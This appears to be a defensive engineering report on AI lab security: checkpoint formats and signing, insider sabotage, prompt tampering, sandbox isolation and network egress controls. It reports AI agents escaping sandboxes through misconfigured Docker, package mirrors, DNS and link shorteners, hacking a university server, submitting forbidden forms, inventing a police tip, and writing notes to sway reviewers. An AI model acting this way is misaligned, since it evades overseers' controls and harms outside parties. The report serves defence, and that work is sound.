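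Python's documentation warns users to open only pickle files that they trust. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loader has by default accepted only a short list of harmless types. But a filter on a dangerous format can have flaws. A few months after that release, PyTorch's developers disclosed that in earlier versions a malicious file could run code even when the user had switched the filter on.

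Data-only formats avoid the problem because they contain no instructions to follow. A file in Hugging Face's safetensors format starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, which the loader copies into memory. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the loader, but the loader is small and simple, so there is much less to get wrong.

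To resume a run, a laboratory needs training state as well as the model's weights. This state includes the optimiser's settings and the position in the dataset, and some training programs still save it with pickle. Downloaded models can also come with their own Python files, which some loading tools will run if the user allows it. The example laboratory converts outside models to safetensors inside a sandbox and keeps all code that defines a model in its repository.

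Checkpoints need a safe format as well as a signature, because an attacker who has taken over the trainer can get a malicious pickle file signed like any other checkpoint. With a data-only format, the same attacker can still corrupt the model but cannot use the file to take over the machine that loads it.

### The intern at ByteDance

In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with his team's model training. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company alleged that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). It said the damage was limited to one research project.

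凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report by the technology desk of the Chinese outlet Phoenix, describes a fuller account written by people who worked on the affected projects. According to that account, on July 30, 2024, team members looking into a failed run happened to notice that someone had altered PyTorch inside the container on one machine, including the component that feeds examples to the model. Login records showed that only the owner and the intern had used the machine. The next day the team found code in the intern's own directory that appeared designed to disrupt training, including the way it divided data between machines.

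Before that, according to the document, the team had spent May to July investigating intermittent faults. In a run on many machines, an occasional failure can come from the hardware, the data, the settings or the code, and ruling out each one means rerunning the job. The intern had attended the meetings where his colleagues tried to find the cause.

He disputes much of this. In a podcast in October 2026, he admitted stopping or stalling a colleague's programs by hand about five times in ten days. He said that the colleague had been stopping other people's jobs and that he did not need more computing power himself. The document, which three people have signed, says that two projects suffered for four months, including a video generator of strategic importance to the company.

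A court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for a public apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in mid-October 2026.

If the document is right about how the team found the changes, code review could not have stopped them, because the altered files were in a library on a running machine and never passed through the repository. The intern could log in to a machine running someone else's job and edit its software, so the team seems to have lacked both a limit on such logins and containers whose software nobody can edit after they start. A daily comparison of the installed files with the hashes of the original image would also have revealed the change, if it ran from outside the machine. Signing the checkpoints would not have helped, since the trainer itself was producing the damaged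 ones.

The document also alleges that the intern gave colleagues PixArt, an existing open-source model, to test as his own project's work. This is unproven, and 凤凰网科技 had received no response to the new allegations from him or from ByteDance when it published. A signature would expose this sort of substitution, because the open-source model's files would not match any manifest from the project's trainer.

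### The change to Grok's system prompt

In May 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat printed, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. xAI reversed the change but did not disclose who had made it or how.

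xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but the company said it "was circumvented in this incident", a statement also quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised further checks to keep employees from changing the prompt without review.

Fortune (2025) reported a similar incident from three months earlier, in which an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. Users of X spotted the instruction because they could read the prompt.

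By May, a rule required someone to review prompts, but the servers evidently accepted one that nobody had reviewed. In Google's system, the settings of a protected job go through the same review as its code, and Borg won't start the job unless they have passed. A serving machine could enforce prompt review in a similar way by checking each prompt's hash against a list of approved versions.

xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. Publication lets outsiders object to a bad instruction, as they had in February. It does not let them confirm that the servers are using the published text, so it would not necessarily expose another change made behind the repository's back.

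### Anthropic's environment freeze

An approved file can also be faulty from the start. Anthropic used an automated system to review all its reinforcement learning environments before and during training runs, and people decided what to do about each one it flagged. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than the system could vet them. The runs that had trained on the model's written reasoning were a further concern.

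To address both problems, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month in April. The quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the shared software beneath the environments, while the owners of individual environments tested and repaired them. Rewards and environments now have to follow an agreed specification. Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using, and each repaired one needed a new certification before it could enter another training run.

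Anthropic found cases in which human reviewers had dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm and left a flawed environment in training. It is now making warnings harder to dismiss. The automated review also missed some flawed environments. Anthropic suspects that its work on environments prevented more severe incidents. Its experiment with 80 hackable environments offers some support for this, since the company's public models behaved better in the same simulations than the model trained on those environments. It also suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July.

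A certificate means little unless it applies to one exact version. The example laboratory records the hash of each environment's task, grader and container image, and a change to any of them cancels the certificate. A task can still break when none of these change. The spreadsheet task at OpenAI depended on files that the agent could not reach, and an environment's hash stays the same when an outside file disappears. The laboratory therefore periodically runs a known solution to each task to check that the task can still be solved.

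### Whether AI review is an independent check

Automated code review, such as the one Anthropic runs on infrastructure changes before they merge, is attractive because coding agents write code faster than people can read it. If the example laboratory's agents propose 200 changes a day and a person needs 15 minutes to review each one carefully, human review would take 50 hours a day, or more than six people working full time.

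Google asks for a second engineer so that nobody can act alone. It is doubtful whether two copies of one model meet that standard. If two reviewers each miss one harmful change in ten, both will miss one in a hundred when their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten when they always make the same mistakes, in which case the second review adds nothing. Copies of one model share their training, so they probably have more mistakes in common than two engineers would, though nobody has published a measurement for this kind of review.

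Deliberate attempts to get something past a reviewer are harder to guard against than honest mistakes. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It had picked up the habit in environments whose prompts did mention one. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the environments. A model that has learned to write for its reviewer can influence the review through the text being reviewed. The reviewer might also side with the author, as most of the agents on OpenAI's message board did when other agents proposed attacking Hugging Face.

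However, some evidence suggests that a copy of a model can disagree with an original that has reasoned its way to a wrong conclusion. In Anthropic's tests on its July incidents, fresh copies of Mythos 5 were better than the original at recognising a real system. People are not a reliable standard either, since Anthropic's reviewers dismissed warnings that were correct.

An AI review is therefore a useful filter on every change, but it should not count as the second person's approval for changes that could weaken the controls. The example laboratory reviews code with a different model from the one the author used, and first shows it the code without the author's comments or explanations. A model from another developer would be even more independent, but using one may mean sending unreleased code to a competitor, unless the laboratory runs an open-weight model on its own machines. People approve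 changes to graders, permission rules, the build service and the reviewing model's instructions. If these make up a tenth of the 200 daily changes, reviewing them takes five hours a day.

### One checkpoint from trainer to serving

Suppose a training job at the example laboratory finishes a checkpoint of 28 files of 5 gigabytes each. The job computes a hash of each file and sends the hashes to a signing service in the control plane. The service uses the scheduler's records to look up the code, data, settings and starting checkpoint the job used, adds these details to the manifest and signs it. The job never holds the signing key, so someone who takes over the job cannot sign a false account of where the checkpoint came from.

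The checkpoint store recomputes the hashes as the files arrive and locks the files. An evaluation job checks the signature and hashes again, loads the weights from the safetensors files and records its results against that manifest. If the results are good, two people approve a release record, which names the exact manifest, system prompt and serving software to use together. Each serving machine copies the files to its own disk, compares everything with the release record, and loads the model only if it all matches.

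| How someone substitutes a file | Where the laboratory catches it |
|---|---|
| Alters it on the way from the trainer to the store | At the store, because the hash differs from the manifest |
| Uploads a replacement with a researcher's stolen credential | At the store, because researchers may not add checkpoints |
| Takes over the storage machines and edits the disk | At the evaluation or serving machine, before loading |
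| Offers an older checkpoint with a valid signature | At the serving machine, because the release record names another manifest |
| Swaps the file on the serving machine after the check | Nowhere, unless the machine loads the same copy in memory that it checked |
| Sabotages the trainer before it saves the file | Nowhere in this chain; only the evaluation might notice |

An older checkpoint used in place of the correct one is easy to overlook because its signatures and hashes are all valid. Only the release record shows that it is the wrong file, so the laboratory has to protect that record as closely as the signing key.

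During reinforcement learning, the trainer continually sends new weights to the inference service, and nobody can approve a release every few minutes. The inference servers instead accept weights only from their own run's trainer and check the hashes automatically. Hashing all 140 gigabytes in sequence at one gigabyte a second would take over two minutes. Hashing the 28 files in parallel takes about five seconds if the storage can keep up, which is less than one per cent of the time between updates if they come every ten minutes.

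## Isolating the code that a model runs

The example laboratory checks an agent's sandbox image against an approved hash before the agent starts work. The agent then runs commands that nobody has reviewed, and it may install software or write its own programs. The harm these can do depends largely on what the sandbox shares with the host, the machine it runs on.

The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices for every program. Programs use the kernel through system calls, and Linux has several hundred of these. The kernel has complete control of the machine, so a program that exploits a flaw in one of these calls may gain complete control too.

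### Five grades of isolation

The weakest sandbox is an ordinary process running on the host under a user's account. It shares the host's kernel, files and network connection, although the operating system can restrict its use of them. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that the company's coding agent works this way on users' computers, where the system limits which files a command can change and blocks its network access. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a similar tool for Linux that needs no administrator rights to set up. A kernel flaw exposes the whole machine, and even without one, the process can read whatever the rules don't block.

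A container restricts what a process can see and do. Namespaces hide other processes, files and networks, and control groups limit processor time and memory. A filter called seccomp can also block selected system calls. But all the containers on a host use its kernel, so one exploit can expose the host and every other container. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) lists seven flaws from 2022 to 2024 that allowed escapes from containers. Dirty Pipe, a kernel flaw, let an ordinary user write to files that should have been read-only. Leaky Vessels, a flaw in runc, the program that starts containers, could expose the host's files.

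gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the real one. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself. An attacker may therefore have to break gVisor first and then the host's kernel. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) ranks gVisor's isolation below that of a virtual machine because the host still handles some of the calls.

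A microVM has its own complete kernel, which the processor's virtualisation hardware isolates from the host's. Firecracker is a minimal program for running microVMs, and Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside them. An agent that takes over the microVM's kernel still has to get through the software that runs the virtual machine and emulates its disk and network devices. A flaw in that software exposes the host and its other microVMs. Moore and Zenla point out that Firecracker relies on KVM, which is part of the host's Linux kernel, so the isolation still depends on that kernel.

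Researchers disagree about how much safer this is. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) found Kata no better than conventional containers on a measure based on how much of the host's kernel code each platform uses. The measure does not show how much control an attacker has over that code, so it is weak evidence that the two are equally easy to escape. In a talk on July 1, 2026, reported by The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj argued that microVMs were clearly the best choice for agents. He said escape was still possible but required a substantially harder chain of exploits.

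A separate physical machine shares no kernel or working memory with other workloads, but it usually still shares a network, storage and the management system that operators use to restart it. A flaw in that management system could expose many machines at once. Anything that one job leaves on the disk or in the firmware, the software stored on the hardware itself, also remains there when the next job runs on the same machine.

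### What each grade costs

Moore and Zenla measured how long containers and microVMs take to start when their images are already on the machine. *Quark* (2023) measured the memory that Kata adds to each container, and *Caging the Agents* (2026) reported how gVisor affected agents in a healthcare system.

| Grade | Time to start | Added memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Under 10 milliseconds (*Sandlock*'s design goal) | Very little | Nearly that of the host |
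| Container | 0.57 seconds | No second kernel | Close to that of the host |
| Container with gVisor | 0.68 seconds | gVisor's own kernel | Calculations unaffected; sequential file reads 20–40% slower |
| MicroVM | 1.9 seconds (Kata); 2.4 seconds (Firecracker) | 184 megabytes (Kata) | Calculations unaffected with Kata; heavy file work slower |
| Physical machine | Usually minutes | A whole machine | That of the host |

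Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which sells a rival to these products, and they ran their tests on a single eight-core machine. Their start times cover everything up to a running container, whereas *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes an agent sandbox built on Firecracker, gives boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds for the virtual machine alone. Firecracker also ran at only half of Docker's speed in Moore and Zenla's calculation test, but they think its container software made poor use of the four processors they assigned to it.

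How much gVisor slows an agent depends on what the agent does. In a test of a simple web server, which makes many system calls, gVisor took 220 milliseconds and Docker, the standard container software, took 15. In the healthcare system, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, which hardly matters when the agent waits between half a second and three seconds for the model to respond. The slowdown would matter more for agents that compile software all day. Edera's product was 5 per cent slower than Docker at building a Linux kernel, but 52 per cent faster than Kata and 59 per cent faster than gVisor.

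Some tasks also fail under gVisor because it does not reproduce Linux exactly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes initially using gVisor for all training sandboxes. As tasks became more complex, including some that used several containers at once, a growing number ran into missing features and subtle bugs. The developers moved those tasks to Kata, which provides stronger isolation and in this case was also more compatible.

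MicroVMs use more memory than containers. Huang and colleagues report that one of DeepSeek's machines can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. Each machine has about 1.6 terabytes of memory, which works out to about half a gigabyte per container or two gigabytes per microVM. Some of this gap may arise because DeepSeek uses microVMs for more demanding tasks.

MicroVMs add little overhead for the example laboratory. A Kata microVM takes 1.3 seconds longer to start than a container, which adds about nine hours a day to 24,000 runs that last 24,000 hours in total. Running 1,000 microVMs takes about 184 gigabytes of extra memory. Giving each agent a physical machine would be far more expensive. Moore and Zenla put the cheapest bare-metal machine in Amazon's cloud at more than $4 an hour, so 1,000 of them would cost at least $96,000 a day. A laboratory that rents its computers may still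 need a few bare-metal machines, because many cloud machines are virtual and cannot run microVMs.

Preparing the files for a task can take much longer than starting the sandbox. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) replaces containers with lighter restrictions on the host's kernel. It prepares an environment in 24 seconds, a quarter of the time taken by the container-based system it was compared with, and cuts one set of stored environments from 295 gigabytes to 13.5. These savings are attractive for training, but developers can also save time without weakening the isolation. DeepSeek found that fetching whole images at the start made a job take 1.7 times as long, so it loads each part of an image only when the sandbox needs it.

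The laboratory therefore runs every agent in its own microVM. It also runs the upper tier, which includes hacking evaluations, on separate physical machines from the routine coding tasks, so an upper-tier agent that escapes its microVM does not end up on a machine running those tasks.

### Settings that can undo the isolation

A microVM with a shared folder containing passwords protects less than a well-configured container. The settings must also restrict the code even if it tries to bypass them. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a draft scale that rates how well a restriction does this, from 0 to 4. A rule that the confined program can ignore scores 1, and one that the kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3. Amazon's "no egress" label would have scored 0 on the machines where nothing enforced it.

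The code should run without administrator rights. In an ordinary container, the administrator is the same user as the host's administrator unless the operator maps it to an unprivileged account on the host. Operators often start a container in "privileged" mode so that the task can start containers of its own, but this removes most of the container's restrictions. A microVM has its own kernel, so it can run such a task without giving it any rights on the host.

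Code can run with more rights than even a careful operator intended. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* warns that one microVM tool ignores the user named in the container's image and always starts as administrator. An administrator inside a microVM can switch off any monitoring that runs there and has more ways to attack the emulated devices, but does not control the host.

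The sandbox should contain none of the host's files and no management socket, a local channel through which programs tell the container software what to do. Docker's service usually runs as administrator, so a program with access to its socket can effectively control the machine. People typically share the socket with a container so that a build or test can start other containers. ZME Science's *Chat GPT's new O1 model escaped its environment* describes a related mistake in a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model. The target of a hacking task had failed to start, and the model used a misconfigured Docker interface to get the flag, the hidden text it had been asked to find, without solving the task. OpenAI said its infrastructure did not rely on the boundary the model had crossed for security and remained secure.

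Shared files can also let an attack spread beyond the sandbox. The Codex sandbox lets commands read most of the user's files because compilers and other tools need them, but this may expose configuration files that contain API keys. OpenAI also warns that an agent could alter a locally installed tool that the user's editor later runs outside the sandbox. On a personal computer, users may accept these risks so that the agent can work with their existing tools. Training sandboxes have less need for shared files, since the image can contain everything the task requires.

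Credentials should stay outside the sandbox too, because every program the agent runs can read whatever is inside it. OpenAI's research environment gave agents the shared credential for the package mirror directly. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026), OpenAI's newer toolkit for outside developers keeps credentials away from the agent's code by separating the program that directs the agent from the machine that runs the code.

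*Tracekit Box* applies this idea to tasks that require a login. The microVM holds only a placeholder, and a proxy on the host swaps in the real credential when a request goes to an approved address. If the placeholder or the credential appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request. It also removes the credential from replies. This prevents the agent from stealing the credential, but the agent can still send harmful requests to the approved address. People often overlook the internal address from which a rented cloud machine obtains its own credentials. Any program on the machine may be able to query that address.

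Resource limits prevent one run from using up resources that other runs need. DeepSeek's example of a simple session allows four processor cores and four gigabytes of memory, and stops the sandbox after 300 idle seconds. An idle limit does not stop an agent that stays busy, so a run also needs a total time limit. It also needs caps on disk space and the number of processes. Limits can be too tight, however. Fedora Magazine warns that its microVM tool's default memory is so small that the system may kill the agent's programs, which could make the task impossible.

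Containers can slow one another down even when each stays within its limits, because they wait for the same kernel locks. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) found that ordinary containers and gVisor both slowed down when neighbouring workloads demanded a lot of memory. Firecracker did not slow down over time, because each microVM manages its own memory after starting. A kernel crash, like the one an agent's text search caused at DeepSeek, would stop every container on the host.

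Finally, every run needs a clean environment. For short tasks, DeepSeek reuses containers that it created in advance, with "best-effort cleanup" after each task. Anything the cleanup misses could pass an answer or a message to the next task. A laboratory can avoid this without long waits by starting microVMs in advance and using each one only once. Teams often share a writable cache between runs to save downloads, which recreates the problem of OpenAI's message board. OpenAI's toolkit can restore an interrupted run in a new container, but the saved sandbox state includes any changes the agent has made.

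### Accelerators

GPUs weaken several of these boundaries. A container that uses a GPU sends requests to the manufacturer's driver, a large piece of software that runs inside the host's kernel. gVisor passes many of these requests to the same driver, so it offers less protection than usual. The software that connects containers to GPUs can also be a weakness. One of the seven flaws on Moore and Zenla's list was in Nvidia's toolkit for this purpose, and could give a malicious container access to the host's files.

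A virtual machine can take direct control of a whole GPU and run its own copy of the driver. A flaw in the driver then affects only that virtual machine. But a GPU can read and write the computer's memory by itself, so the host has to restrict which memory the GPU can reach, using a hardware unit called an IOMMU. If the operator misconfigures the IOMMU, the virtual machine may be able to reach the host's memory through the GPU. The GPU's firmware also remains after the virtual machine is gone. Signed firmware makes tampering difficult, and the operator can check the firmware version before the next job starts.

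Earlier jobs can also leave data in the GPU's memory. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. It let one program read what another had left in a small, fast area of the GPU's memory, including enough data to reconstruct a language model's answers. The flaw did not affect Nvidia's GPUs. Operators can reduce the risk by clearing the memory and resetting the device between jobs.

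Most agents do not need a GPU in the sandbox, because the model itself runs on separate inference servers. The exceptions are tasks in which the model writes GPU programs. DeepSeek runs these in its reusable containers, which it recommends for tasks that need the least isolation. Several containers can share one GPU, or a task can reserve a GPU for speed. Reserving a GPU also prevents other tasks from using it at the same time, but does not prevent problems with data left over from earlier tasks. The example laboratory runs such tasks on one separate machine, gives each task a whole GPU and resets that GPU afterwards.

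### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing protects a workload from the host, whereas a sandbox protects the host from the code inside it. The processor encrypts the workload's memory with a key that the host's operating system and administrators cannot obtain. Some recent GPUs extend this protection to data on the GPU. Before sending anything secret, the owner requests an attestation from the hardware, which is a signed statement of what software has started and on what kind of processor. The owner can then release the key that decrypts a model's weights only if the statement matches an approved version.

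This helps a laboratory that stores unreleased weights on rented machines, because a dishonest administrator at the cloud company could not simply copy them from memory. It does not restrict an agent inside the protected area, which can still read a file and send it elsewhere if it has permission to do both. Attestation does not show that the approved software is free of flaws. The host can still stop the workload, and it may learn something from timing and other side effects.

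Confidential computing also limits monitoring, because a host that cannot read a workload's memory cannot inspect it for signs of an escape. Monitoring then has to rely on the workload's traffic or on software inside the workload. The example laboratory's agents run in sandboxes that contain no secrets, so confidential computing would add complexity for little benefit.

### Stronger sandboxes at OpenAI and Anthropic

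After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI required virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code that models write. Its August statement also required stronger isolation for software that could be compromised while processing a model's output, such as a grader that opens a file from an agent. If the file exploits a flaw in the grader, the agent's code runs wherever the grader does, so the grader needs its own sandbox.

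OpenAI's sandboxes in July already ran inside virtual machines, but agents still reached the internet through the package mirror. A virtual machine cannot prevent this when the laboratory has deliberately connected it to a vulnerable service. The chief executive of Coder argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome, which is true only if the configuration also covers the services the sandbox can reach.

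OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes restricted sandboxes, virtual machines around the workloads and a barrier around the whole cluster. It says an incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI's own tests support this, since its agents found hidden channels in the hardware and ways to escape virtual machines, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

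Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cyber evaluations to "more robust isolation" in August. It mentions testing its "virtualization stack", which suggests that it also uses virtual machines. The company admitted that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the environment. When it reviewed recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden resources. Models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. These results come from the company's own automated monitors, but they suggest that misconfiguration was a more frequent problem than flaws in the sandbox software.

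### How much a second layer adds

Suppose a sandbox has two layers, and each fails to stop 1 per cent of escape attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 per cent of attempts (0.01 × 0.01). With 100 attempts a day, one would succeed about every 100 days.

Suppose that a fifth of the first layer's failures also defeat the second, perhaps because both layers trust the same administrator account. Both layers then fail together in 0.2 per cent of attempts. In the other 0.8 per cent where the first layer fails, the second fails 1 per cent of the time, which adds 0.008 per cent. The total is about 0.21 per cent, or one successful attempt every five days. The second layer still helps, but the combination fails 21 times as often as it would if the layers failed independently.

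A laboratory with two decent layers gains more by making them more independent of each other than by perfecting the second. In the calculation above, halving the second layer's own failure rate, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, reduces the total only from 0.208 to 0.204 per cent. Halving the share of failures that defeat both layers reduces it to 0.109 per cent.

Real failure rates are hard to know, and they rise sharply once an agent finds a flaw that identical sandboxes share. The numbers are most useful for comparing designs before anyone has found a way to breach them.

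Nesting one container inside another on the same host gives weak protection, because a single kernel flaw can defeat both. A container inside a microVM is better, since an agent that uses such a flaw to escape the container is left in the guest kernel and must still escape the microVM to reach the host. The same reasoning applies to network rules. An agent that takes over the guest can remove any rules that the guest kernel enforces. The example laboratory therefore enforces its rules on a separate gateway, which an agent could not reconfigure even with full control of the host.

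## Restricting network connections

The example laboratory's gateway can enforce network rules that no sandbox can change, but the laboratory still has to decide what to permit. Some agents need software packages or web pages to finish their tasks, and training jobs have to load checkpoints and send out their logs, so the laboratory cannot use the simplest rule, which is to block everything.

### Building the rules

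The laboratory blocks all outbound traffic by default, then permits individual connections. Blocking only a list of forbidden addresses fails whenever an agent finds a destination that nobody thought to forbid. Blocking by default also makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone forgets to permit a necessary connection, a task breaks and its owner complains, whereas forgetting to forbid a dangerous one causes no visible problem.

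Each workload then gets a list of the connections it needs.

| Workload | Permitted connections |
|---|---|
| Training job | Checkpoint store, package mirror, log collector, its own inference servers |
| Routine agent run | Package mirror |
| Hacking evaluation | Its own practice targets |
| Coding agent | Code repository |
| Package fetcher | Two public package registries, package mirror |

The package fetcher is a new machine that connects to the internet in place of the mirror. It downloads the packages on a list the operators maintain and copies them to the mirror. It accepts no requests from the mirror or from agents, so an agent that gains control of the mirror still cannot make anything fetch an outside page.

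The laboratory uses each task's design to work out which connections the task needs, then checks the list of permitted connections by running a known solution. Operators of ordinary software often build such lists by reviewing the connections the gateway refuses and permitting those that seem useful. This is risky with agents, because the refused connections include both connections the task needs and attempts to escape the environment.

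All traffic from the sandboxes goes through the gateway, which compares each connection with the list, forwards or refuses it, and records the decision. A simple firewall checks only the destination's numerical address, which many unrelated websites can share. A gateway that handles web requests can also check the site's name and whether the request sends data or only reads it. Because most web traffic is encrypted, the gateway has to decrypt it to make these checks. Anyone who takes over the gateway can then read everything that passes through it, including credentials.

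Even a short list of permitted sites can let an agent reach sites that are not on it. If a permitted site fetches pages on its users' behalf, or lets anyone store files or run small programs, the agent can use it as a relay. OpenAI found that in July its agents had used several ordinary public services this way.

A second layer then enforces the same refusal at a separate point. OpenAI now requires two layers for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and an independent one around the cluster. If both layers take their rules from the same file, one wrong line opens both. The example laboratory therefore keeps the detailed lists on its gateway and gives its outer firewall a single crude rule that blocks every machine in the cluster except the package fetcher from connecting to the internet. This rule almost never changes, so there are few chances to get it wrong.

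Finally, workloads must not be able to change the network rules. In a rented data centre, the network boundary consists of settings that anyone with the right credential can change through a programming interface. On July 19, agents that had obtained administrator access at OpenAI created load balancers, which accept incoming traffic and distribute it among machines. This may have exposed part of the company's internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI has since added controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own boundaries or creating new outbound paths. At the example laboratory, the accounts that can change the gateway and firewall cannot be used from inside the cluster, and a second person must approve every change.

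### What "no internet access" means

A sandbox has no internet access only if it cannot reach the internet either directly or through a chain of machines, each of which can make the next send or fetch something. The claim that a sandbox has no access therefore depends on every service it can reach, and on every service that those can reach in turn. If a sandbox can use four services and each of them can use five others, someone has to check up to 24 services, and one mistake makes the claim false.

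After the July incident, OpenAI likewise named shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links as possible indirect paths. On July 20, it deleted the private links between its research containers and its web cache.

| Service | How it can become an indirect path | How to close the path |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | It fetches a package that it does not have | Stock it in advance from a separate machine |
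| Web cache | It loads the live page when it has no stored copy | Return stored pages only |
| Name lookup (DNS) | It passes unknown names to outside servers | Answer from a fixed internal list |
| Logging and metrics | It forwards records to an outside company | Store the records inside, and let sandboxes only add to them |
| Login service | It consults an outside identity provider | Let the relay outside the sandbox handle logins |

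DNS, the domain name system, translates a name, such as a website's, into a numerical address. A program sends a query to a local server called a resolver, and if the resolver does not have the answer, it queries other servers on the internet. A program that can only look up names can therefore still send a little information out of the organisation with each query and receive a little with each reply.

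Security engineers have long known about this weakness. Researchers at the security company Check Point found it in the environment where ChatGPT runs code, which could send out users' data through DNS despite restrictions on outgoing traffic, according to *OpenAI patches ChatGPT flaw that smuggled data over DNS*. OpenAI fixed it on February 20, 2026. Operators tend to overlook DNS because they think of it as basic infrastructure, and firewalls commonly allow it because few network services work without it.

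The example laboratory's routine sandboxes need the address of only one machine, the mirror, so the laboratory writes that address into each sandbox's image and gives the sandboxes no access to a resolver. A larger developer whose agents practise web browsing cannot do this so easily, because a browser looks up names constantly. The developer can instead run a resolver that holds only the names in its own test environment and has no connection to any other resolver.

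### The September 20 incident

On September 20, 2026, seven months after the ChatGPT fix, an OpenAI model in training used DNS to get out of an environment that should have had no internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent was working on an information-search task when it discovered that it could use a DNS resolver, through which it sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI attributes this to a misconfiguration and wrote that the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

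The incident doesn't seem to have damaged any other company's systems, but rewarding an answer from the chatbot would have reinforced the search for a way out.

It was the first unauthorised internet access that OpenAI had reported since it announced tighter controls in August. Kahn adds that Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to that claim when he wrote.

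By September, OpenAI had forbidden high-risk workloads from accessing the internet, directly or indirectly. The policy was sound, but a setting in one service did not match it. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further, and resumed on October 1. A second layer of network restrictions helps when a setting is wrong only if it also covers name lookups.

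### Training on stored web pages

On October 23, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without live internet access. The models instead use an "offline world", a large collection of indexed and stored web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, but may communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some evaluations may still use it.

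According to OpenAI's statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, the model found a way out of the offline world on September 20, so at least part of it already existed by then. Some press reports instead present the offline world as a response to the September incident and the tests that followed. A store of web pages removes a reason to permit internet connections, which makes it practical to block them all, but it does not confine anything by itself.

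OpenAI kept some connections to the training environment for metrics, logging and authentication, and its testers found flaws in nearly all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still depend on outside connections. OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it did not describe them.

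It is not yet clear whether stored pages are realistic enough. OpenAI says models can still learn to browse, search and use applications from them, but UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, which relays a TechCrunch report, points out that nobody knows how well this will work compared with the open internet.

OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a feature with the same design, which answers from indexed and stored pages. It recommends the feature for general research, but not for work that needs current information or a guarantee that a particular page is available. If a user asks for a page missing from the store, ChatGPT may be unable to retrieve it.

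In training, a missing page can make a task impossible, as missing files did at OpenAI in May. A developer can avoid this by writing tasks from the pages it has stored, so that every answer is available. Stored pages also help research because they do not change, so later runs can repeat exactly the same task.

Models can read stored copies of web pages, but a stored page cannot take a booking or reject a badly completed form, so developers need working imitations of sites for tasks that involve interaction. A model that trains only on imitations might also learn that its actions on websites have no consequences, and behave the same way on real ones. This is speculation, but some of Anthropic's models did attack real companies after deciding that the attacks were part of an exercise. Developers could reduce the risk by making the grader penalise actions that would do harm on a real site.

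### Anthropic's limits on evaluations

Anthropic announced its restrictions on October 9, two weeks before OpenAI did. It stopped most use of the live internet in internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

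The decision followed a review of evaluations in which models were allowed to use the web. After running into an error in a scientific tool hosted by a university, Claude Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in one of the tool's scripts and used it to run commands on the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before submitting it. In another run, a model sent the police a tip with invented details, which the recipient's system treated as spam. Some models used link-shortening services as another indirect path around the limits of their web tools.

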